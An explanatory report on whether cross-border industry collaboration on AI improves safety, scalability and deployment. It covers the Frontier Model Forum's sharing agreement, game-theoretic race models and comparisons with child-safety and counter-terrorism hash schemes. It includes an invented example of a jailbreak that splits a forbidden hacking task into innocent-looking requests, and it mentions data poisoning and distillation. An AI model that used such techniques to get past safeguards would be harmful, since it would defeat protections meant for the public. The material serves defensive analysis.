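# Whether cross-border industry collaboration on AI improves safety, scalability and deployment practice

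## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Cross-border industry collaboration on AI is joint work, or a continuing exchange of knowledge, between companies in different countries that build or use AI. It ranges from confidential sharing of technical data about attacks to public alliances with a founding statement. Companies, industry bodies and some governments argue that it makes AI systems safer, cheaper and more reliable to run for large numbers of people, and better managed once in use. The most prominent companies in the debate are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

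The idea is older than AI, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, cited airlines as a precedent in September 2026 when he said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Governments had already made a similar case for their own laboratories. In May 2024 ten countries and the European Union signed a statement in Seoul that set up a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test AI models. The Atlantic Council (2024), a US think tank, expected the institutes to share findings and data and to agree on common testing methods. Competing firms have more to lose by sharing than public laboratories do, so the argument needs more evidence when companies make it.

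### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. Firms in different countries face the same problems with their AI systems.
2. Each firm sees only part of those problems.
3. Passing knowledge to another firm costs less than leaving that firm to rediscover it.
4. The firm that receives the knowledge acts on it.
5. Because it acted, fewer people come to harm, or systems cost less and fail less often.

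There is decent evidence that firms face the same problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. However, errors on exam questions and forecasts are only indirect evidence of shared safety failures. Neither study tested whether a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its developer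 trained it to refuse) that works on one company's model also works on another's.

This likeness also limits what companies can learn from each other, because if two companies' models shared every weakness, either company could in principle find all of them by itself. Their users differ more. OpenAI's investigators found Chinese-language accounts using ChatGPT to refine phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and a Russian group using it to write prompts that seemed meant for another AI video model. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator, said in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) that his team gets "just a glimpse" of such operations. Public reports can fill some of the gap without any private arrangement. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI welcomed the threat reports published by Google and Anthropic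 because they gave a fuller picture.

Sharing safety information requires spending on lawyers, secure channels, and staff who can tell a serious warning from a trivial one, even though a jailbreak is often just a piece of text that can be copied for free. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that six large US companies support, had to build a legal and technical system for its members' sharing agreement, partly to stay within antitrust law. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that vague mandates can bury recipients in low-value information. It does not estimate what sharing costs, or what it would have cost recipients to discover the same information themselves.

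The step that advocates most often assume without proof is that recipients act on what they receive. For example, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer who studies how US competition law treats safety work between rivals, lists among the reasons for sharing incidents that it "prevents repeated mistakes". Sharing does so only if the receiving firm changes something. A firm can fail to act on a warning because the fix would delay a launch, the attack fails on its own model, or the message reached nobody whose job was to read it. The Frontier Model Forum reported that its first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" across member firms, but it neither described nor counted them.

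Companies that commit to sharing information can be just as vague about what they will send. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined developers' safety frameworks, the published rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. One framework scored 25% on sharing information with peers and government bodies. It mentioned several kinds of outside contact but didn't specify what the company would share or when.

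Even a recipient that acts on shared information may not change the outcome. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert influence operation against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help. The wider campaign relied partly on locally deployed models, especially Chinese ones. Developers normally cannot see what users do with models that run on the users' own machines, so no exchange between developers would have revealed how those models were used.

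### Who collaborates, and across which borders

Frontier developers get most of the attention, but far more firms deploy AI. Deployers use models in places such as banks, hospitals and call centres, and they meet failures in ordinary use that a developer may never see. Industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum bring companies together and run communication channels between them. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or safety practices. Some belong to governments. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's director cited the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the cyber skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in which a British public body examined an American product.

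"Cross-border" can mean several things, and advocates rarely specify which. In the weakest sense, US firms with customers around the world share knowledge with one another. If Microsoft learns of a weakness from Amazon and repairs it, that may protect a user in Nairobi, but no knowledge has passed between companies of different countries. Much of what is called global collaboration is of this kind. The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it is a unit of Alphabet, Google's US parent.

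Collaboration between firms in allied or friendly countries is closer to what "cross-border industry collaboration" suggests. The Trusted Tech Alliance, launched at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, has founders from four continents, including Ericsson, Jio Platforms, NTT, SAP, Cassava Technologies, Anthropic and Microsoft. Verdict (2026) counted fifteen firms, while Microsoft's announcement (2026) listed sixteen. They agreed on operating principles for everything from semiconductors to cloud services, a much broader but less substantial commitment than exchanging safety findings. Microsoft gave largely commercial reasons for the alliance, saying that customers want reliable suppliers at a time of trade disputes and distrust of technology.

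In its most demanding sense, cross-border collaboration means collaboration between firms in rival states, above all the United States and China. Some information sharing within one country is directed against firms in the other. Claims Journal reported that a bill from US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies exchange information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Evidence that six US firms benefit from sharing with each other is therefore weak evidence about sharing between Chinese and American firms, where trust is lower and the law is stricter.

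The table of forms of collaboration draws on Felstead's list of what frontier developers could do together. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

| Form | What the firms do | Why it should help |
|---|---|---|
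| Joint testing | Run common evaluations or red-team each other's models | Catches dangerous behaviour that a firm's own tests miss |
| Incident sharing | Tell each other about safety failures and near misses | Keeps one firm from repeating another's mistake |
| Exchange of methods | Pass on safety techniques, measures and working practices | Spreads what works and saves duplicate research |
| Pooled resources | Share computing power for safety work | Lets smaller firms run heavier tests |
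| Standards | Write and adopt common technical rules for testing and governance | Makes results comparable and open to audit |
| Agreed pauses | Stop development when a model crosses a set danger threshold | Gives time to investigate and add safeguards |

Felstead is concerned with safety, specifically the risk that commercial competition pushes developers to neglect it. Nothing in the table aims to make AI cheaper or more reliable to run. The scalability and deployment parts of the claim depend on other kinds of exchange, such as shared software and protocols, and on firms telling each other how their systems behaved with real customers.

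### Safety, scalability and deployment practice

An AI system is safe to the extent that it does not cause serious harm or help people to cause it. People disagree about which harms to address first. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) summarises a meeting at which many participants, particularly those from the Global South, wanted to start with harms already happening, such as discriminatory systems and misinformation, while prominent technology circles concentrated on extreme future risks. The Forum's agreement covers only extreme future risks, flaws in frontier models and attacks on those models, so it could succeed completely without fixing a biased hiring tool.

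One measure of a model's safety is the share of serious jailbreaks that succeed against it. The test has to include new jailbreaks, because a company can block a known list without making its model more robust. It also needs a scale for seriousness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents version 1.0 of a scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. The scale scores how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

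Scalability is the ability to serve more users and run larger workloads at acceptable cost and reliability. A simple indicator is the cost of completing a thousand requests of a fixed kind while the service stays available 99.9% of the time. Deployment practice is how an organisation tests, releases, monitors and corrects an AI system in real use. One indicator is the median time between the first report of a fault and the correction reaching users. Progress on one need not mean progress on the others. For example, an extra safety filter may stop more jailbreaks but also make every request slower and more expensive.

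### Activity, adoption and outcome

Evidence for the argument comes at three levels. Activity means that firms shared something, such as a jailbreak, a test or a description of an accident. Adoption means that a recipient changed what it does, for instance by retraining a model so that the jailbreak stops working. Outcome means that harm, cost or failure fell. Each level is harder to observe than the one before it, and companies mostly publish evidence of activity. The achievements of the Forum that Meserole listed for Congress in June 2026 were all activity: a working channel for sharing, more than $10 million for research and evaluations, and new practices and standards.

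The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, makes a slightly stronger claim. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and the Forum stated that this had supported their efforts to improve their models. This is a general claim that members used what was shared, and the update has no data on outcomes. The Forum has a good reason to withhold some details, since a detailed account of which attacks worked would help attackers. That doesn't explain the lack of totals, such as how many shared jailbreaks recipients have blocked and how many days it took them, which would reveal little to attackers.

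Outcome data alone would still not show whether collaboration caused an improvement. Suppose the success rate of serious jailbreaks halved at six companies in the year after they began sharing. The cause might be the sharing, a training method that everyone had picked up from published research, or a new generation of models that happened to be more robust. Separating these explanations would require comparing the six companies with others that did not take part during the same year.

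Comparisons of members with non-members can be skewed by a selection effect, a difference between the two groups that existed before the members joined. The Frontier Model Forum's entry requirements make such a difference almost certain. According to its *Membership*, a firm must already publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risk, have review processes that can delay or suspend a release, and support outside safety research. For the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme technological risks, had reviewers grade nine AI companies. The top four, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all belong to the Forum. The companies that received failing grades, xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (European), do not.

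The Forum may not be the reason its members score higher. The index rewards governance and safety frameworks, which are much the same things the Forum requires for entry, so members would probably score higher even if they had never worked together. The pattern is also recent. In the previous edition, xAI, which was not a member, ranked fourth, and Meta, which already was, ranked sixth, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades also don't measure outcomes, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that they do not certify how safely a model performs in production.

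Selection can also work in the opposite direction, when firms with a poor record join to benefit from a good reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, counted this problem, which economists call adverse selection, among the main challenges to industry self-regulation, along with free-riding, in which a firm benefits from others' contributions while contributing little itself. His example was Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry began in 1989 in response to its bad public image. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied its effects by comparing members with other chemical firms. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that members had cut pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, in a sample of 1,500 companies and after allowing for plant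 size and type of product (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Responsible Care was a code of conduct with no means of enforcement, so the result is little evidence of whether firms fix the jailbreaks they share, but it does show that a programme can have many members and much activity while its members fall behind the rest of the industry.

The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. Suppose the success rate of serious jailbreaks falls from 40% to 20% in the year after a group of firms joins a sharing scheme, and from 50% to 35% at firms that stay outside. Members improved by 20 percentage points and outsiders by 15, so sharing might explain the 5-point difference. This estimate is reliable only if both groups would otherwise have improved equally. The Frontier Model Forum plans to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, which would be a chance to measure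 these rates before and after those companies join the pilot. The sample will be small, and firms outside the pilot can still read the Forum's published guidance, so the comparison group may get some of the benefit and make the scheme look less effective than it is.

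## Why rivals might share safety work, and how sharing can raise risk

Companies have an obvious reason to keep what they know from competitors, so advocates of sharing have to explain why a sensible firm would help a rival. For AI, the standard explanation comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper treats safety as a collective action problem, in which every firm would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being careless.

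Careful development takes time and money, because a company has to test its system, delay the release if the tests go badly, and sometimes abandon a project. A company that was certain to be first could accept this, but one with a rival close behind might lose its lead. If it cuts safety work to stay ahead, the rival has a reason to do the same. Both then hold roughly the same positions as before, but their products are more dangerous.

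Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they mostly don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, lawsuits and lost customers make an unsafe drug expensive for its seller. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, because customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

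### A game between two firms

The table shows the problem as a game with invented payoffs. Each cell lists firm A's payoff first, then firm B's.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A cuts corners | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Askell and colleagues call a firm's four possible payoffs *a* (both are careful), *b* (only this firm is careful), *c* (only the rival is careful) and *d* (neither is). If the firm believes that its rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is the better choice when

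p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

With the numbers in the table, the left side is 4p and the right side is 4p + 1, so firm A does better by cutting corners however much it trusts firm B. If lawsuits and bad publicity reduce the payoff for cutting corners alone from 5 to 3, A does better by being careful when it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If shared safety tools also raise the payoff for being careful alone from 0 to 0.5, the threshold drops to 33%.

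These changes match three of the five conditions that Askell and colleagues say make cooperation more likely: high trust (a higher *p*), low advantage from exploiting a careful rival (a lower *c*) and low exposure to being exploited (a higher *b*). The other two are a larger shared upside when everyone is careful (a higher *a*) and a larger shared downside when nobody is (a lower *d*).

"Cooperation" in this argument means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, which a firm could do without sharing anything. Sharing can help firms do this. Joint research can produce solutions that make caution easier, and it shows each firm what the others are working on. Opening development to outside scrutiny gives rivals a reason to trust each other, and Askell and colleagues suggest doing it in small steps so that no firm risks much at any one stage. They also recommend correcting false beliefs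 about how far firms' interests conflict and rewarding firms that keep to high safety standards.

The argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that this may be wrong, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If it is right, competition can keep firms racing towards a goal that they expect to leave them worse off. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work) and found that this happens once there are enough firms. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a firm anyway, so it may as well try to win.

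### When knowing more about rivals increases danger

Even if trust between firms helps, they can increase risk by telling each other how far they have got. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one counts.

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
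2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c − s*, wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill mostly determines who wins the race, but when it is low, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

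Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone, for three levels of information. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters more (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
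| Lower enmity, skill matters less (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, the leader can see how close the second team is. It chooses the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to cut its own precautions and overtake. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, that level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. When a team knows only its own capability, it takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, are the most cautious because they can't tell whether they are weak or whether a rival is close.

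Complete ignorance is never the more dangerous option in this model, but companies that test their own systems can hardly remain ignorant. Their practical choice is between private and public information, and which is safer depends on the setting. Public information is safer with lower enmity and a low *μ*.

The result concerns information about capability, meaning how close each team is to winning, and does not cover safety methods, jailbreaks or accounts of accidents. Every team in the model can already trade one point of score for one point of safety, so no team has a technique to teach another. Armstrong and colleagues even list shared technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, and they warn that secrecy about capabilities can hinder trust.

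Sharing safety information can also reveal how capable a company's model is. For example, a company might warn its rivals that its unreleased model broke into a corporate network without help during a test. The warning is useful to the rivals, but it also shows them that they are behind.

Armstrong and colleagues assume one race and one decision about safety, but the answer changes when firms can keep adjusting to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms face a disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is low, they race anyway. When it is high enough, they can hold back out of self-interest. Hiding new capabilities for a while makes this restraint harder to sustain, because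 a firm can use the delay to build a lead before its rival can respond.

Even full openness about capabilities could slow a race under the right conditions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative calculation in which three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They took 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power they could put into research. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all three would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each company's research would increase the danger from its own systems as well as everyone else's. Gan notes that real publication comes late, leaves some research out, and also reaches foreign rivals.

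Fudenberg and Koh's setting looks closer to today's AI industry, because frontier developers repeatedly release models and watch each other's releases. Armstrong and colleagues' warning would be more relevant if companies came to believe that one of them was about to take a decisive lead.

### Safer methods can lead to riskier use

A firm can share a safety method without revealing anything about its progress, but the method can change what the recipient does next. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for exploring this problem, based on a model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. The model starts from a curve that shows the best performance a firm can get at each level of safety. A new safety method lifts the curve, so the firm could keep the same performance and be safer, or use some of the gain to build a more capable system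 and get ahead of its rivals.

Economists call this second response risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, written by the team that built the tool with Trager, compares it to the effect of seatbelts and bicycle helmets, which may encourage people to take more risks. The added risk usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, but when firms are racing it may cancel all of it.

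Suppose a firm's AI agent performs 100 risky tasks a day and fails at 2% of them, which gives 100 × 0.02 = 2 failures a day. A rival then shares a method that cuts the failure rate to 1%. If the firm responds by giving the agent 150 tasks a day, failures fall to 150 × 0.01 = 1.5, but if it gives the agent 250, they rise to 250 × 0.01 = 2.5. The firm has more failures than it started with whenever it assigns more than 200 tasks a day.

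Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in total risk, like the one at 250 tasks, highly unlikely in practice. In the model, it happens only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the competition. The more realistic worry is a smaller benefit than expected. The calculation also ignores the value of the extra tasks, which may be large, and treats all failures as equally bad, even though fifty more customer emails a day would pose much less risk than fifty more changes to a hospital's computer systems.

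The safety benefit of sharing a method depends on the firm that receives it. A reckless firm may already be near the point where further performance is prohibitively expensive, so it can't use the safety gain to raise performance much, and any improvement in safety reduces risk. A somewhat cautious firm has room to increase performance, and a small safety improvement may tempt it to do so. Only a very large improvement is guaranteed to make the outcome safer for that kind of firm.

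This is awkward for the Frontier Model Forum, whose entry requirements favour cautious firms. If its members are holding back performance for safety, they are the most likely to turn a small shared improvement into more capability. Less careful firms outside the Forum might gain more safety from the same method, but only if they adopted it. A firm that cares little about safety has little reason to adopt a method that has any downside for it.

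Some safety methods also increase capability directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of having models write out their reasoning before they answer, which improves their performance and makes them easier to oversee. A firm that shared such a method would help its rival compete. For this reason, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends judging safety research by the balance between its effects on safety and on general capability. By that standard, a method that blocks dangerous requests and leaves the model otherwise unchanged is a better candidate for sharing than one that makes the whole model more reliable at planning.

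### Who pays for the work

A firm might also respond to shared safety knowledge by doing less safety work of its own. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) analysed this problem for companies defending against hackers. In its model, each of two firms chooses how much to spend on security to minimise that spending plus its expected loss from a breach. When the firms share information, each benefits from a fraction of the other's spending, at no extra cost to the other.

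In the simplest version, a partner's shared work is a perfect substitute for a firm's own. Suppose each firm would spend 100 on its own, and each shares half of its work. Each then spends about 67 and gets 33 worth of protection from its partner. Both firms are as secure as before and spend a third less.

Security can also improve while spending falls. Gordon and colleagues give a formula in which shared work and a firm's own work reinforce each other. If a breach would cost each firm 100 and each shares three-quarters of its work, spending per firm drops from 9 to 4, and the chance of a breach drops from 10% to 5%. In another of their examples, spending falls from 1.70 to 1.56, but the chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still gains because it saves more on security than it loses from the extra breaches.

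Gordon and colleagues proved that, in their model, sharing always lowers the firms' combined costs if someone can enforce it for free. They call this an increase in social welfare, but the calculation counts only the two firms. AI failures often harm people outside the firms. Suppose each breach in the last example also did 5,000 worth of damage to the public, fifty times the firm's own loss. The extra breaches would then cost the public more than the firm saved.

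Enforcement matters because a firm gains nothing directly by sharing its own work. Its partner responds by spending less, so the firm receives less in return. When Gordon and colleagues let each firm decide how much to share, both shared nothing. Forcing them to share did not fully solve the problem, because each firm still ignored how its spending benefited the other. A little more spending by either would have reduced their combined costs. Gordon and colleagues proposed charging each firm for its partner's actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy in return. An industry body would need to verify those losses and know how each firm's spending affects its risk, which seems far beyond what any AI body could do now.

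The prediction of no voluntary sharing is too pessimistic for AI, because the Frontier Model Forum's members do exchange information about jailbreaks and security vulnerabilities. One reason may be that they deal with each other repeatedly, so they can cut off a firm that takes information without sharing any. Another may be that Gordon and colleagues assumed a breach at one firm does not affect the other's profits, whereas a serious AI accident could bring stricter regulation for the whole industry, which gives each company a stake in its rivals' safety. But an accident can also benefit rivals if customers leave the company that had it and move to them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Forum's members share their best work or only what they lose little by sharing.

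Firms can also free-ride by waiting. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a firm may delay deployment to learn from its rivals' experience. They also found that an advantage to being first can lead firms to deploy too early, and that this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. AI models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes, and shared methods could make the models more alike and early deployment more likely.

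One way to deal with free-riding is to make the recipient give something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and a trailing competitor agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards for leading are high, the deal prevents a race only if the gap between the two is the right size. An agreement between companies to hold back would also raise problems under competition law.

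### What to share and what to withhold

The table rates safety practices by how much they reveal about a model's abilities and how useful they would be to an attacker or a rival. The ratings are judgements, since there is little data on what happens after firms share each practice.

| Practice | Risk from sharing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for assessing risk | Low | They describe a procedure and reveal little about the model |
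| Third-party audits and staff background checks | Low | Similar procedures already exist in other industries |
| Divided duties, so that no one person can alter or leak a model | Low | Rivals gain no capability from copying them |
| Red-teaming methods | Low | The methods are less dangerous than the successful attacks they produce |
| Incident reports | Mixed | Details can reveal new abilities or expose the firm to lawsuits |
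| Protection of model files against theft | Mixed | General advice helps defenders, but exact details can help thieves |
| Evaluations | High | Results can alert rivals to dangerous abilities that also have commercial value |
| Alignment techniques, which make a model pursue the goals its developers intend | High | They are hard to separate from improvements in capability |

A high rating does not justify keeping everything secret, because sharing better evaluations and alignment techniques could also prevent more harm than sharing better background checks. Firms may need to share the evaluations and techniques with fewer recipients, or share the method but withhold results that show how capable a new model is.

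For the low-risk practices, open publication has advantages over a private exchange. It reaches small companies, foreign companies and firms that no industry body would admit, without requiring a separate agreement between each pair of firms. It also lets outside researchers find mistakes. Companies can use published work without contributing any, but a firm loses little when a rival copies its procedure for dividing up staff duties. Publication can still lead everyone to adopt the same procedure and miss the same dangers, so firms should keep testing alternatives.

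Computer security firms often publish general advice but share the details of how to carry it out only in direct exchanges or closed groups. AI companies could do the same by publishing how they search for jailbreaks and sending working jailbreaks only to firms that can fix them. After an accident, they could explain which safeguard failed and how they repaired it, without giving the model's test scores or the date of its next release.

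Capability information is the hardest case because the models give conflicting results about whether sharing it helps. Disclosure could make a close race more reckless, as Armstrong and colleagues found, but Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that hiding the information makes mutual restraint harder. A third-party evaluator could ease this tradeoff by examining unreleased AI systems and telling rivals only whether each company is keeping to an agreed limit. This would give the companies some of the assurance they need to hold back without revealing exactly how close the race is.

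Withholding information does not prevent risk compensation. An agreement can restrict what recipients do with shared material, as the Frontier Model Forum's does, but a firm can comply and still deploy its newly safer system more widely. To find out whether the shared method reduced harm, firms would have to report total serious failures as well as the failure rate. In the AI agent example, the rate halves whether the firm assigns 150 tasks or 250, and only the total shows that assigning 250 left people worse protected.

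## Sharing threats and vulnerabilities between firms

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about attacks on their models and about dangerous abilities they find in them. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the looser arrangement it grew out of. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on the misuse of its models, the Forum made sure the right researchers at the other companies heard about them. The agreement added a confidential channel for material a company would not want to publish.

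### What the companies agreed

Members can share three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let someone get around a model's safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and what methods they use.
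- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or operating without human control.

The third kind is the most delicate, because such a report also shows rivals how far the sender's own model has got.

The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses for the information companies share. Companies may use it to detect threats, train safer models, prepare for incidents, design evaluations, strengthen safeguards, do safety research, write internal safety policies, monitor for misuse and find flaws in their own systems. Every use must serve safety or security. A company that used a rival's report to make its own model better at hacking would break the agreement, but the rival would struggle to notice because it can't see what goes into another company's training.

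The Forum says its systems also keep exchanges confidential and protect intellectual property, but its public descriptions don't explain who inside a company may read a report or what happens to a member that misuses one.

Companies also worry about what governments might do with shared information. The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part can require them to report to a regulator. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows, especially for information about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

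### From one company's discovery to another's fix

The Forum has not published an example of a shared jailbreak, so this one is invented.

1. Company A notices a user who gets help with hacking by splitting a forbidden task into a dozen innocent-looking requests. Its red team tries the same trick and succeeds in 30 of 50 attempts.
2. A checks that the agreement covers the finding. It does, because the jailbreak unlocks help with cyberattacks. A trick that only made the model swear would not qualify.
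3. A writes a report with the requests, the success rate and the conditions under which the trick works. It leaves out the user's identity and the design of its own filters.
4. A sends the report through the Forum's channel, and it reaches a safety engineer at company B.
5. B tries the trick on its own model and succeeds in 12 of 50 attempts. If it had failed every time, B might have stopped here.
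6. B generates thousands of variations and uses them to train the model to refuse. The agreement specifically allows companies to create artificial training data for this purpose.
7. B tests the model on variations that it has not seen before and checks that it still answers ordinary programming questions. The trick now works once in 50 attempts, so B releases the new version.

Step 4 counts as activity, and steps 6 and 7 count as adoption. To show an improved outcome, B would need evidence that fewer real attackers get useful help. An attacker who finds the trick blocked might reword it or switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer monitoring its use.

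When firm A reports a jailbreak to firm B, B has to do most of the work. A had to investigate the jailbreak anyway, so reporting it takes little extra effort, while B has to find engineers to test it and repair the model. A sharing scheme can therefore achieve very little, even if firms report readily, when the recipients don't act on the reports.

### What the Forum has reported

The Forum has provided good evidence of activity in the first year but little evidence of adoption, since it has neither counted nor named the fixes that members made. It has published nothing on outcomes.

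The exchange has produced resources that can remain useful after any single jailbreak is fixed. In its February 2026 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum said it had used shared information to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as a question about how a virus spreads. Companies could use the test data to check whether their models make sensible decisions about which of these prompts to answer. The Forum planned to share more about these resources later in the year, though it considers some of its material too sensitive to release publicly.

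In May the Frontier Model Forum was still working on its planned pilot with non-members, which is to start with other frontier developers. Its web page on the scheme, *FMF Information Sharing*, listed no update after May when last checked in late June, and no announcement that the pilot had begun. Meserole still counted six members in June, all American, so the agreement remains cross-border only in the weakest sense.

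### Two schemes that publish numbers

Companies that share information about child abuse and terrorism also have good reasons for secrecy, but they publish totals every year. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety, runs a programme called Lantern. A company that finds child sexual abuse on its service can send other participating companies a signal, such as a web address, an account name or a hash (a digital fingerprint of a file). Those companies then search their own services and decide what to do. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a similar database of hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents.

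The figures in the table come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* and GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

| | Lantern, 2025 | GIFCT database, end of 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 31 enrolled, of which 15 shared signals | 39 GIFCT members, not all of which use the database | 6 |
| Amount shared | 983,602 signals | About 2.4 million hashes, 123,500 more than a year earlier | Not published |
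| Action by recipients | Against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content | Not published | "Concrete" improvements, not counted |
| Errors | No error rate; companies withdrew 44,210 signals for various reasons | No error rate; about 2% of hashes have feedback from members | Not published |

Lantern's figures show that activity can be a misleading measure of success. Companies shared almost as many signals in 2025 as in all the programme's previous years combined. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* recorded action against 102,082 accounts and 135,077 web addresses in 2024, but those totals fell by 69% and 80% in 2025. Only action against pieces of content rose, from 7,048 to 17,778.

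This doesn't necessarily mean that Lantern became less useful. Reporting results is voluntary, companies keep changing how they count, and the Tech Coalition treats its figures as a minimum. But it also acknowledges that some signals describe old activity that recipients have already dealt with, and that companies are sharing less information about accounts. In 2025 about 96% of signals were web addresses or hashes, and fewer than 1% were account details.

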